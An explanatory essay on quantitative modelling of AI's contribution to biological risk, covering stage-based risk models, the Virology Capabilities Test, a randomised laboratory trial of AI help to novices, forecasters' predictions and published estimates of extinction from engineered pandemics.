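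SaferAI, a research organisation, set out a general procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Modellers choose scenarios, split each one into the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and harm, and estimate each factor for attackers without AI. They then pick a benchmark for each factor and ask experts how the factor would change if an AI system could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty. A simulation combines the answers into a curve relating test scores to risk, so assessing a new AI system requires only a new test score. The drawback is that one scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work. SaferAI has tested the procedure in depth only on cyberattacks.

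*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies this approach to the danger thresholds that AI companies set for themselves, to look for a common minimum. Its illustrative calculation for cyberattacks starts from an estimated $500 billion a year in worldwide damage and finds that public access to a highly capable AI model could add about $68 billion. It gives no probability or death toll for biology, where a risk model "cannot be back-tested against outcomes that do not exist".

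The paper does describe what a biological threshold could look like. The lower thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all cover roughly the same risk, that AI helps people with modest training or resources cause serious biological harm. A common minimum threshold would apply when AI multiplied the chance of a successful attack by more than a set ratio, such as two, at the 90th percentile of a simulation. The increase would also have to come from the hardest stages of an attack, because AI already does well on the stages that mainly require information.

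A ratio is an odd choice for a threshold, because doubling a 0.05% chance of success and doubling a 20% chance both meet it. Using the ratio's 90th percentile also makes the threshold easier to reach when experts are less certain. That may be sensible caution, but better evidence could then end the restrictions on a model even if neither the model nor the central estimate changed.

European rules already call for developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, reports no consensus on what qualifies.

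### When the same person passes every stage

Suppose an attack has four stages and half of all attackers would pass each one. Multiplying gives 0.5^4, or about 6%. This is correct only if attackers who pass one stage are as likely as any others to pass the next. But people who are good at one difficult technical task are usually better at others too. The three groups below all have a 50% pass rate at every stage.

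| Attackers | Chance of passing all four stages |
|---|---|
| Everyone has a 50% chance at each stage | 6% |
| Half have a 90% chance at each stage, half have 10% | 33% |
| Half always pass, half always fail | 50% |

Multiplying probabilities works if each one is the chance of passing a stage for people who passed the earlier ones. In the middle row, the right numbers to multiply are 50%, 82%, 89% and 90%, because the people who reach the later stages are mostly the capable ones. It is a mistake to ask experts how many people could pass each stage and then multiply the answers as if they were chances for those who got that far. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, say that published work on AI risk tends to overlook this kind of dependence.

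Ignoring dependence between stages makes the baseline too low, but it can also exaggerate the effect of AI. Suppose AI gives the weaker half of the middle group a 90% chance at one stage. The simple product rises from 6% to 11%, but the true figure barely moves from 33%, because the weaker attackers still fail at the other three stages. If AI helps them equally at all four stages, both calculations reach 66%, which is a tenfold increase from the simple baseline but only a doubling from the correct one. Researchers can therefore infer little about the overall risk from a trial that tests one stage at a time, unless they know how the same people would do at the other stages.

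The usual remedy is to estimate each type of attacker separately, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends and as Righetti does with his three levels of training. This removes only part of the problem, because people within one type, such as science graduates, still differ greatly. Another option is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events influence which, that includes the attacker's skill as a shared cause of success at several stages. Such networks need many more probabilities, and the workshop paper notes that experts find it hard to supply well-calibrated ones.

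Experts' errors can also be linked across stages. Suppose one expert gives 80% for each of three stages and another gives 20%. Averaging their answers at each stage and then multiplying gives 12.5%. Multiplying each expert's answers first gives 51% and 0.8%, which average 26%. For this reason, SaferAI's simulation draws all its values from one expert at a time. But it doesn't link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although more people would probably try if success were more likely. Righetti's AI scenario includes that link.

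### Missing routes and unnecessary steps

A model also understates the risk if it includes only one route through a stage that has several. If there are three independent routes, each with a 10% chance of working, an attacker who can try them all has a 1 − 0.9^3 = 27% chance of completing the stage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* says two of its six biological stages have several routes, and warns that a single small number for either would be too low. The increase is smaller if the routes can fail for the same reason, and disappears if the attacker can try only one and all are equally likely to work.

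Some routes will be missing from a model because nobody has thought of them. Modellers can add a "leak" term, a small probability of success by an unlisted route. SaferAI sets this term to zero for simplicity and says it doesn't claim to have included every path. Asking experts a single broad question about the chance of completing a stage can partly avoid this problem, because they may allow for routes the modeller didn't list.

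Too many steps can instead bias the estimate downward. If Mueller had grouped his 20 obstacles to nuclear terrorism into ten and still given each a 50% chance of stopping the attacker, the attacker's odds of success would have been one in 1,024 instead of one in a million. The true probability can't depend on how finely an analyst divides the task, so the 50% figures have to change with the number of steps. SaferAI tells modellers to leave out steps that an attacker could skip, and steps whose causes of failure an earlier step already covers.

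### Cautious guesses and false precision

Analysts often choose a slightly pessimistic value to be safe. If they double each of six factors, the result is 64 times too high. If they use the 95th percentile for every factor, and the six factors are independent, lognormal and equally uncertain, there is less than a 1 in 30,000 chance that the true product is that high. Simulation avoids this error because it rarely draws six extreme values at once. It doesn't correct central estimates that are all too high or all too low, as they might be if every expert on a panel is unusually worried.

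Uncertainty grows as factors multiply. If an analyst knows each of five independent factors only to within a factor of three either way, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 12 either way. An estimate of 0.15% then means a range from 0.013% to 1.8%, so its second digit carries no information.

Detail can hide this uncertainty. DHS simulated the spread of diseases with models that needed inputs nobody had measured, and Parnell and colleagues say that this created an "illusion regarding the precision of the results". The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) also found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results. Such mistakes are easier to miss in a model with thousands of inputs. A recent example of detail hiding uncertainty is Anthropic's trial of how much Claude Opus 4.5 helped people write laboratory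 protocols. The measured uplift was 1.97, just below the company's threshold of 2, but the sample was small and the published figure had no confidence interval, so the gap between the two numbers is probably meaningless.

### What explicit factors reveal

SaferAI replies to such objections that using numbers makes disagreements easier to find. Two people who call a risk "significant" may mean very different things, but if they estimate the same factors numerically, they can find the one on which they differ. Numbers can also make errors easier to detect. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, analysts know to review it.

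The first part of this reply is convincing. Splitting the 2022 tournament's estimates into steps showed that most of the gap on extinction came from a single step, and Righetti's published factors made it possible to see his conflicting rates for presidential plots. In a small test, SaferAI secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities that a cybersecurity expert was reviewing, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. But the test had only one reviewer, and a biosecurity expert would have far less evidence for spotting a false number.

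These benefits depend on the model being small and public. Nobody could usefully argue over 5,448 probabilities for each of 28 agents, especially in a classified report. The benefits also depend on people agreeing on the model's structure. Someone who thinks it omits the main route, or that attackers would switch to another, can't express that view by changing a factor.

The second part of the reply works much better for cyberattacks than for biology. Even if AI raised the annual chance of an epidemic tenfold, from 0.15% to 1.5%, a decade without one would still have an 86% chance, so it would hardly count against the prediction. SaferAI also suggests publishing predictions of the results of AI-assistance trials before the trials take place. For biology, this could test the estimates of laboratory success, but not those of how often people try or how many would die.

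## Forecasts of AI assistance compared with later results

Forecasters have made two large errors about AI and biology, in opposite directions. Most forecasters in the 2025 survey expected AI to take at least five more years to match a top team of virologists on a written test, but it took a few months. Later that year, a second panel expected AI to more than double novices' success in a laboratory, but novices with AI did slightly worse than those with only the internet.

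### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure how well an AI system can troubleshoot failed virology experiments. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists submitted more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who wrote them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. This left 322 questions, 221 with an image. They cover standard methods that could be misused, but exclude the most hazardous material.

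For comparison, virologists averaged 22.1% on questions about the methods they had named as their own specialities. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that they could use the internet. The score is low partly because a question can have several correct answers, and only a complete selection counts. The answer key is also the consensus of a few virologists, and SecureBio concludes that individual experts miss this consensus more often than it had expected. Models trained on the whole field's writing are good at finding it. A high score therefore means that a model gives the advice a panel of virologists would give, which a beginner may not be able to follow.

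| Model | Date | Score | Share of virologists it beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Early 2025 | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5, before release | April 2026 | 52.0% | 100% |

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist. This was about ten months before experts began answering the 2025 survey, but nobody knew because the results weren't out. The survey used a higher threshold, the performance of the top team of virologists, which o3 reached by April 2025, about two months after the last responses. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI had probably also met another of the survey's conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

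The result is strong evidence that the group's forecasts were too late. It doesn't prove any one forecaster wrong, because someone whose central estimate was after 2030 could still have given a small chance to 2025. Participants in the 2022 tournament also underestimated progress in AI.

The comparison with humans is no longer useful for tracking progress, because GPT-5.5 beat every virologist who took the test. SecureBio had previously found only one model that did so, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best models still get nearly half the questions wrong, but some of these errors may be mistakes in the answer key, because SecureBio has noticed a few cases where models consistently disagree with the key. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of the test with 279 questions and uses only the 107 that need no image, so its results aren't comparable with those in the table.

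### A trial in a real laboratory

To test whether such scores translate into practical help, the non-profit Active Site ran a randomised trial from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, came from the Boston area and had almost no laboratory experience. They worked four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. Earlier public studies of hands-on laboratory work had ten participants or fewer, or covered much shorter periods.

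In a randomized trial, 76 people had only the internet, with AI tools blocked, and 77 also had the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including o3, with the companies' safety filters turned off. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory but no teaching or written protocols, and had to work out which materials to use. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

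The participants attempted five tasks, three of which formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus that can't reproduce on its own. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for each task.

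| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and finished growing cells about six days sooner. After seeing how few people had completed the core sequence, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Their model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.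 This analysis deserves less trust than one registered beforehand, but its estimate fits the step-by-step results.

The trial also provides a rare check on estimates that multiply the success rates for each stage of an attack. Active Site explains the low completion rate as the product of the success rates for the three core tasks. For the AI group, 69% × 16% × 18% is 2.0%, and for the internet group, 55% × 18% × 12% is 1.2%. The actual completion rates were 5.2% and 6.6% respectively, because people who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at the others. Part of this correlation came from the rules, which let people try to produce the virus only after they had grown cells. But leaving out the first task gives only 2.9% and 2.2%, still well below the actual rates. The product also predicts that the AI group would do 1.7 times as well as the internet group, but it did slightly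 worse. There were too few successes for the exact gaps to mean much, but the product would be expected to be too low when some people are better than others at every stage.

### What nine successes can rule out

A result of "no significant difference" can mean that AI had no effect or that the trial was too small to detect one. Only nine people completed the core sequence. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with either a large decrease or a large increase in success. A trial like this would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

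The trial's result is more informative in percentage points. A standard calculation from the nine successes gives a range for the effect of AI assistance on the success rate, from a 10-point decrease to a 7-point increase. Righetti's danger threshold, a gain of 10 points, is outside that range, so the trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models fell short of it for people like the participants over eight weeks.

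The internet group's 6.6% is not a valid substitute for the 1% that Righetti assumed for unaided science graduates in his model. Success in the trial was more likely than it would be for someone working alone, because the virus is easier to make than influenza, the organisers supplied the materials, and participants did the stages as separate tasks without joining them into one project. But the trial lasted only eight weeks, and most novice successes in Righetti's model come much later.

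Real attackers might also get more out of the same models. Righetti, an author of the trial, points out in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that a trial measures the model and its users together. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although images might have helped with troubleshooting. However, Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who used the models more did better at growing cells.

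### What 77 forecasters expected

During the trial, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions of its results. Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table also includes the assumptions the trial's designers used to decide how many people to recruit.

| Who | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
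| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters, median | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial designers | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups overestimated how many novices would succeed, both with and without AI.

The trial showed clearly that the forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI, but not that they were wrong about the proportional benefit. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, about 21 people in that group would have been expected to complete the core sequence, and the chance of four or fewer doing so would have been negligible. If the true rate without AI had been 12%, about nine would have been expected to complete it, and five or fewer would still do so about 9% of the time. The forecasters'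 ratio of 2.3 between the two rates also lies inside the trial's interval.

Virologists forecast the success rates least accurately, but their ratio of 1.3 was closest to the 1.4 that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task. They seem to have overrated novices more than they overrated AI. That could be because experienced people forget how hard the work was to learn, though with only 17 virologists the pattern may be due to chance. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the superforecasters came out lowest and the virologists highest in just over three-quarters of the samples.

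Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters saw the trial's results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people whose predictions of the trial had been most accurate, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. A cut of a third is small for people whose predictions had been so inaccurate, but it is defensible because the forecast was for 2028, when attackers would have much better models.

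The trial also bears on the 2025 survey's estimate of a 1.5% annual risk if AI matched top virologists. Novices in the trial had o3, which had already met that condition, but they gained little. Experts who gave 1.5% because they assumed a high VCT score meant novices could make viruses should now give a lower figure. Those who were thinking of trained biologists, or who took the score as a sign of rapid progress in general, have less reason to revise their estimates.

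### Why high scores didn't help novices more

SecureBio had anticipated the objection that only someone who already knows a good deal could ask questions like those in the VCT. It replied that tutorials, manuals and patient help from AI models could bring a beginner to the point where expert advice becomes useful. Most novices in the trial didn't reach that point in eight weeks. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners can't easily tell when an answer is wrong or what to ask next. During the trial, AI users became less confident that the models were helping, while participants without AI became more convinced that the models would have helped.

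The task results don't fit very well with a common explanation, tacit knowledge, which is the skill people acquire through practice and can't easily write down. Growing cells depends heavily on such skill, and the designers expected it to be hard, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Assembling DNA, which involves more planning on a computer, was one of the hardest tasks and the only one on which the AI group did worse.

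*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by a team from SecureBio and the think tank RAND, examined the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It focused on a planning step in the DNA task that participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, so the bench work looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for a mixture of right and wrong materials, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people had a plan that could have worked. That puts the success rate among people with a workable plan at 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count.

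Models had often given wrong advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better. If all 60 people who reached this step had planned correctly and then succeeded 41% of the time, the AI group's success rate on the DNA task would have been 32% instead of 16%. That is a rough upper limit, and the true figure would probably be lower, because people who planned well may also have been better at lab work. Putting the old questions to new models also doesn't show what a novice would do with the answers. Still, wrong advice is a problem that better models can fix, so the reanalysis makes the 2025 result a weaker guide to 2026.

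### Forecasts for the next trial

Active Site says it intends to repeat the trial, but nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters what a repeat would find. After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters gave a median success rate with AI of 7% for 2026 (the middle half of answers ran from 6% to 7.5%) and 11% for 2030 (8% to 15%).

The forecasters seem to have been surprised recently and to be trying not to be surprised again in the same direction. Their forecasts imply that five years of progress in AI would add about six percentage points. A panel of the same kind had expected AI to reach test scores years later than it did, and the later reanalysis of the transcripts suggests that at least one obstacle has already shrunk. So the 2026 forecast seems more likely to be too low than too high, but there is no data yet to check it against.

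A repeat of the same size wouldn't show whether the rates differ unless the effect were large. In a group of 77 people, a true success rate of 7% would produce five or six successes on average and a true rate of 11% would produce eight or nine, and either could easily produce seven. Reliably distinguishing the two rates would take about 800 people in each group. Researchers could learn more by grading partial progress, as Hong and colleagues did, or by giving participants more time.

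According to METR, cost is not the main obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT, but new models can beat a test within months of its release. Time is a bigger constraint. Companies usually release a model days or weeks after finishing it, while the trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and four new frontier models came out during it. Righetti proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check what test scores mean in practice. This works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do once it has published the weights.

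### How public predictions fared

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that simple extrapolation pointed to a substantial risk that, within two to three years, AI would supply the missing pieces of knowledge for making biological weapons and enable many more people to carry out large-scale attacks. That period ran from July 2025 to July 2026.

He was largely right about knowledge, since o3 beat 94% of virologists on the VCT three months before the forecast window opened. The trial took place as the window opened, and it is evidence against the claim that many more people could act on that knowledge at the time. Whether they could by July 2026 is unknown, because nobody has tested novices with the models of that date. He predicted that people would be able to carry out an attack, so the absence of one doesn't count against him. His phrase "substantial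 risk" is too vague to grade.

In April 2025, OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and that it expected them to get there soon. Two months later, participants in the trial were using those models without safety filters and gained at most a modest advantage. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, it said it still had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm. The warning gave no date and could still prove correct, but it was premature for the models it described.

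In May 2025, Anthropic made the weaker claim that it couldn't rule out this level of help from Claude Opus 4. The claim was reasonable, since the trial included that model and didn't rule out a doubling of success. Both companies' later safety classifications were partly precautionary, so they aren't evidence that the predictions came true.

Commentators went further than the companies. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, which appeared the week SecureBio published the VCT, warned that publicly available AI systems "now risk turning amateurs into capable threat actors". The warning treated AI success on a test for experts as evidence about amateurs, an inference the trial did not support.

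Sceptics argued that chatbots told people nothing they couldn't find with a search engine. In a 2024 RAND exercise, teams that planned a biological attack on paper did no better with a language model than with the internet alone, and *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* concluded the same year that existing models posed no immediate risk. On the trial's main measure, the sceptics were more accurate than every group of forecasters. A prediction of no difference would have missed the observed gap by 1.4 percentage points, while the gap implied by the median forecasts of 12% and 27% was off by about 16 points. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

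The evidence fits the claim that AI gave novices little help in mid-2025 better than the claim that it gave them none. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4.5 also found that people wrote considerably better laboratory protocols with the model than without it. That conclusion about novices does not cover trained biologists, whom no published laboratory trial of this size has tested.

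## Probabilities of human extinction from engineered pandemics, and AI's share

Published estimates of the chance that an engineered pandemic kills everyone, or permanently ruins civilisation, run from 1 in 30 per century to about 1 in 600,000. No experiment can test these estimates, whereas a laboratory trial can correct a forecast about novices. None of the estimates gives AI's contribution, and the calculation that works for smaller epidemics can't supply it.

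### The published figures

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the guesses of participants at an Oxford conference on such risks in July 2008. The median participant gave a 30% chance that the biggest engineered pandemic before 2100 would kill at least a million people, a 10% chance that it would kill at least a billion and a 2% chance that it would kill everyone. For natural pandemics, the medians were 60%, 5% and 0.05%. These medians imply a 20% chance that an engineered pandemic that killed at least a billion people would cause extinction, compared with 1% for a natural one.

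Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to treat the results with caution. They excluded blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and suspected that listing risks separately had biased the answers. The 60% estimate for a natural pandemic killing at least a million people by 2100 also seems too low. Flu pandemics in 1918, 1957 and 1968 each killed roughly a million people or more, and at three per century, the chance of another by 2100 was about 94%. People who were that far off on a question with a good historical record probably did no better on extinction.

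Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave a probability of 0.01% over a century, 200 times lower, in the Global Challenges Foundation's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015). Their figure is for an "infinite impact", which is broader than extinction because it includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. They call their numbers "placeholder estimates" and hoped to refine them with expert elicitation and simulations.

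Ord's 1 in 30 estimate for engineered pandemics covers permanent collapse as well as extinction, over 100 years. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he put the risk from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000. He argues that humans and similar species have survived for so long that a natural extinction risk above 0.1% per century doesn't fit the fossil record. He therefore thinks that most of the remaining natural risk comes from permanent collapse. He has no comparable evidence for the engineered figure, which is his judgement after considering laboratory escapes, state weapons programmes, cheaper biotechnology and the few groups that have wanted mass death.

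In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that none of his estimates had "moved that far" and that the news on pandemics was mixed. Governments had spent little on preparing for the next pandemic, and risky research on pathogens had continued. But companies had produced several Covid-19 vaccines within a year, when experts had expected it to take at least two years, and new ways to detect unknown pathogens and clean indoor air looked promising. Ord usually rounds to the nearest factor of ten, so even a 50% rise in the risk might not change his estimate.

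The philosopher William MacAskill wrote in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that experts he knows typically put the chance of an extinction-level engineered pandemic this century at about 1%. The figure summarizes his acquaintances' views, and Ord was a colleague, so it adds little independent evidence. The 2022 tournament's biorisk experts gave the same figure, while its superforecasters gave 0.01%. Studies since Ord's talk have mostly estimated the probability of smaller disasters, such as the 100,000-death epidemic in the 2025 survey.

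| Source | Outcome | Period | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Extinction | To 2100 | 2% | Median guess at a conference |
| Global Challenges Foundation | Extinction or permanent collapse | To 2115 | 0.01% | Placeholder |
| Ord | Extinction or permanent collapse | 100 years | 3.3% | One person's judgement |
| Metaculus users in 2021, in Williams | Population falls by more than 95% | To 2100 | 0.17% | Crowd forecast |
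| MacAskill | Extinction-level pandemic | This century | About 1% | Views of experts he knows |

The outcomes in the table differ widely in how many people survive. A 95% fall in population would leave about 400 million people alive. The tournament's threshold for extinction, fewer than 5,000 survivors, would mean that more than 99.9999% of humanity had died. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, which argues for more public spending on prevention, sets its threshold for a catastrophe at 5 billion deaths, which would leave about 3 billion survivors.

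### Three models of the annual risk

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk in three ways. They describe the results as rough orders of magnitude.

Their survey model takes the Oxford conference's medians, 0.05% for natural pandemics and 2% for engineered ones, as the ends of a range for the century. Dividing by 100 gives an annual risk between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 5,000. The low end comes from the question about natural pandemics, so it isn't an estimate of the risk from weapons.

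The laboratory model starts from a 2015 risk assessment of research that makes pathogens more dangerous, which put the chance that an accident in the United States causes a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four because they assumed that a quarter of such research happens in the United States, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year worldwide. They then assumed that one in 10,000 of these pandemics would end in extinction or permanent collapse, which gives between 1 in 60 million and 1 in 1.25 million a year.

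The result depends on the assumed rate of one in 10,000, which the paper calls "somewhat arbitrary" and excessively conservative. If the true rate were one in 100, the top of the range would rise to 1 in 12,500 a year, well inside the survey's range.

The power-law model extrapolates from past attacks and wars. For chemical and biological terrorism it uses an exponent of 0.5, which makes attacks about three times rarer for each tenfold rise in deaths. The chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is then (5 billion)^(−0.5), or 1.4 in 100,000. Assuming one attack a year and a 10% chance that such a toll leads to extinction, the annual extinction risk is 1.4 in a million. For wars the exponent is 0.41, so about one war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. Assuming a new war every two years, a 10% chance that biological weapons are the cause of a toll that large, and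 again a 10% chance of extinction, the annual risk is 0.5 in a million.

| Model | Chance per year | Chance per century | Assumption that carries it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 5,000 | 0.05% to 2% | Conference participants can judge tiny probabilities |
| Laboratory | 1 in 60 million to 1 in 1.25 million | 0.00016% to 0.008% | One in 10,000 such pandemics is existential |
| Power law | 1 in 2 million to 1 in 700,000 | 0.005% to 0.014% | The pattern in small attacks continues up to 5 billion deaths |

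The terrorism estimate is too high because its formula assumes that every attack kills at least one person, while only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents in the paper's main source killed anybody. Counting only deadly attacks would cut the estimate about fortyfold. The choice of exponent matters far more. With the values from the earlier extrapolation of ordinary attacks, an exponent of 1.4 and 25 attacks a year that kill at least ten people, the same steps give about 1.7 in a trillion, which is more than 800,000 times lower. An extrapolation this sensitive provides almost no information about the true risk.

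Millett and Snyder-Beattie worry instead that the laboratory and power-law models' estimates are too low, because the models rely on the past and omit new technology that could let many more people build advanced weapons. They also argue that uncertainty should raise a very low estimate. Suppose a model gives a risk of one in a million a year, but there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong and the true risk is one in 1,000. The weighted average is 1.1 in 100,000, eleven times the model's answer. This is a good reason not to trust a figure like one in a million, but it doesn't support any particular higher figure, because the 1% and the one in 1,000 are guesses too.

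They cite Martin Rees as believing that humanity has about a 50% chance of extinction, largely because of such technologies. In his book, Rees gave our present civilisation no better than even odds of lasting the century, which is a weaker claim.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, reviewed every argument in Ord's chapter for the 1 in 30 estimate and found that none of them establishes a risk of extinction. Sceptics already accept most of Ord's facts, including that laboratories leak, that the Soviet Union employed 9,000 scientists on biological weapons, and that biotechnology is getting cheaper. These facts make a bad pandemic plausible. To establish a risk of existential catastrophe, Ord would also have to show that somebody could make a pathogen that almost nobody survives, that somebody would want to, and that the survivors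 could never rebuild.

The history of disease suggests that causing human extinction with a pandemic would be very hard. Ord notes that the great plagues killed 25% to 50% of people in some regions without a continent-wide collapse. Thorstad adds that simple public health measures in Wuhan and the surrounding province may have cut Covid-19 cases 67-fold by the end of February 2020. He also quotes a bioweapons expert's view that 20 years of Soviet work never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that a disease would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and escape countermeasures, and that no known disease has all the necessary traits.

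The best evidence they give for the opposing view is that European diseases, often several at once, killed up to 98% of some Native American peoples, who had no immunity. A loss on that scale today would still leave about 160 million people. Ord's figure therefore depends heavily on the chance of permanent collapse, about which neither he nor his critics have much evidence.

Thorstad also doubts the claims about motive. Ord suggests in one sentence that states might build, as a deterrent, a weapon that threatens everyone, but nuclear weapons already deter and are easier to aim. Ord, like Millett and Snyder-Beattie, says Aum Shinrikyo wanted to destroy humanity, and Thorstad says the research record contradicts this. The dispute about Aum doesn't settle much, because R.I.S.E. did aim to kill most of humanity.

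Thorstad wrote in his essay that nobody believes 10,000 repeats of Covid-19 would include an existential catastrophe. One reader correctly objected that the repeats should be of natural pandemics in general, some of which might kill more than half of the people they infect. The comparison also makes Ord's estimate look higher than it is, because his 1 in 10,000 is for a century. At about five pandemics per century, it implies one existential catastrophe in 50,000 pandemics.

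The same reader pointed out that today's amateur biology is a poor guide to amateur biology in 2085, for which no evidence can exist yet. Another replied that defences will improve too, and that researchers could at least check whether laboratory accidents have become more common as the technology got cheaper. Ord's estimate covers a century, so the point about 2085 weakens the case against him. The long horizon also means that his estimate depends mostly on decades about which nobody knows much.

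Thorstad says most experts are deeply sceptical of high estimates. The papers he cites in his essay reject alarmist accounts of terrorists and amateur scientists, but that is different from estimating the risk over a century from all actors, including states. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* argues that the surveys are too small and too selective to show what experts think. If that is right, neither side can claim expert support.

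Some defenders of high estimates say they can't publish their best evidence because it is an information hazard. Thorstad complains that effective altruists have been reluctant to tell him what the threat is supposed to be. Silence is weak evidence about whether strong secret evidence exists. If someone gives a 50% chance that it exists and expects people who have it to keep quiet 90% of the time, hearing nothing should lower that probability only slightly, to about 47%.

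Secrecy can't justify all of the gaps in Ord's published case. The case is also thin on whether isolated communities would survive and whether a few million survivors could rebuild an industrial society, which researchers can mostly discuss in public.

### AI's share of the risk

AI's share is the risk that AI adds, divided by the total risk:

share = (risk with AI − risk without AI) / risk with AI

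In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the estimated risk rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, so AI's share is (1.5 − 0.3) / 1.5 = 80%. Righetti's estimate rises from 0.15% to 1.05%, which gives a share of 86%. Epidemiologists use the same ratio to calculate the fraction of lung cancers caused by smoking.

The 80% figure assumes that AI causes the whole rise in risk. In the earlier example of fast and slow futures, the ability itself raised the risk by only half, so its share is 33%. The 80% also applies only if a model has matched top virologists. If a forecaster gave that a 10% chance, and so put the risk at 0.17% otherwise, the ability's share of the overall 0.3% risk would be about 44%.

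Applying the 80% AI share to Ord's 1 in 30 estimate of extinction risk from engineered pandemics does not give a meaningful figure, because the result depends on whether his estimate already includes AI. If it does, AI accounts for 2.7 percentage points of it. If it is a baseline that AI multiplies by five, the total is 17% and AI accounts for 13 points. Ord meant it as an overall view of the century, which favours the smaller number, but he formed it before modern chatbots and never estimated AI's share separately.

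A bigger problem is that AI could affect small and large disasters quite differently. Suppose the baseline risk of an epidemic is 0.3% a year, one in 1,000 of those epidemics ends in extinction, and AI adds 1.2 percentage points of risk by helping novices. If the novices' epidemics are mostly much milder, with only one in 100,000 ending in extinction, AI accounts for 80% of the epidemics but about 4% of the extinction risk. Suppose instead that AI adds no epidemics but makes each one ten times as likely to kill everyone, perhaps because design tools help the most skilled people. AI then accounts for none of the epidemics but 90% of the extinction risk.

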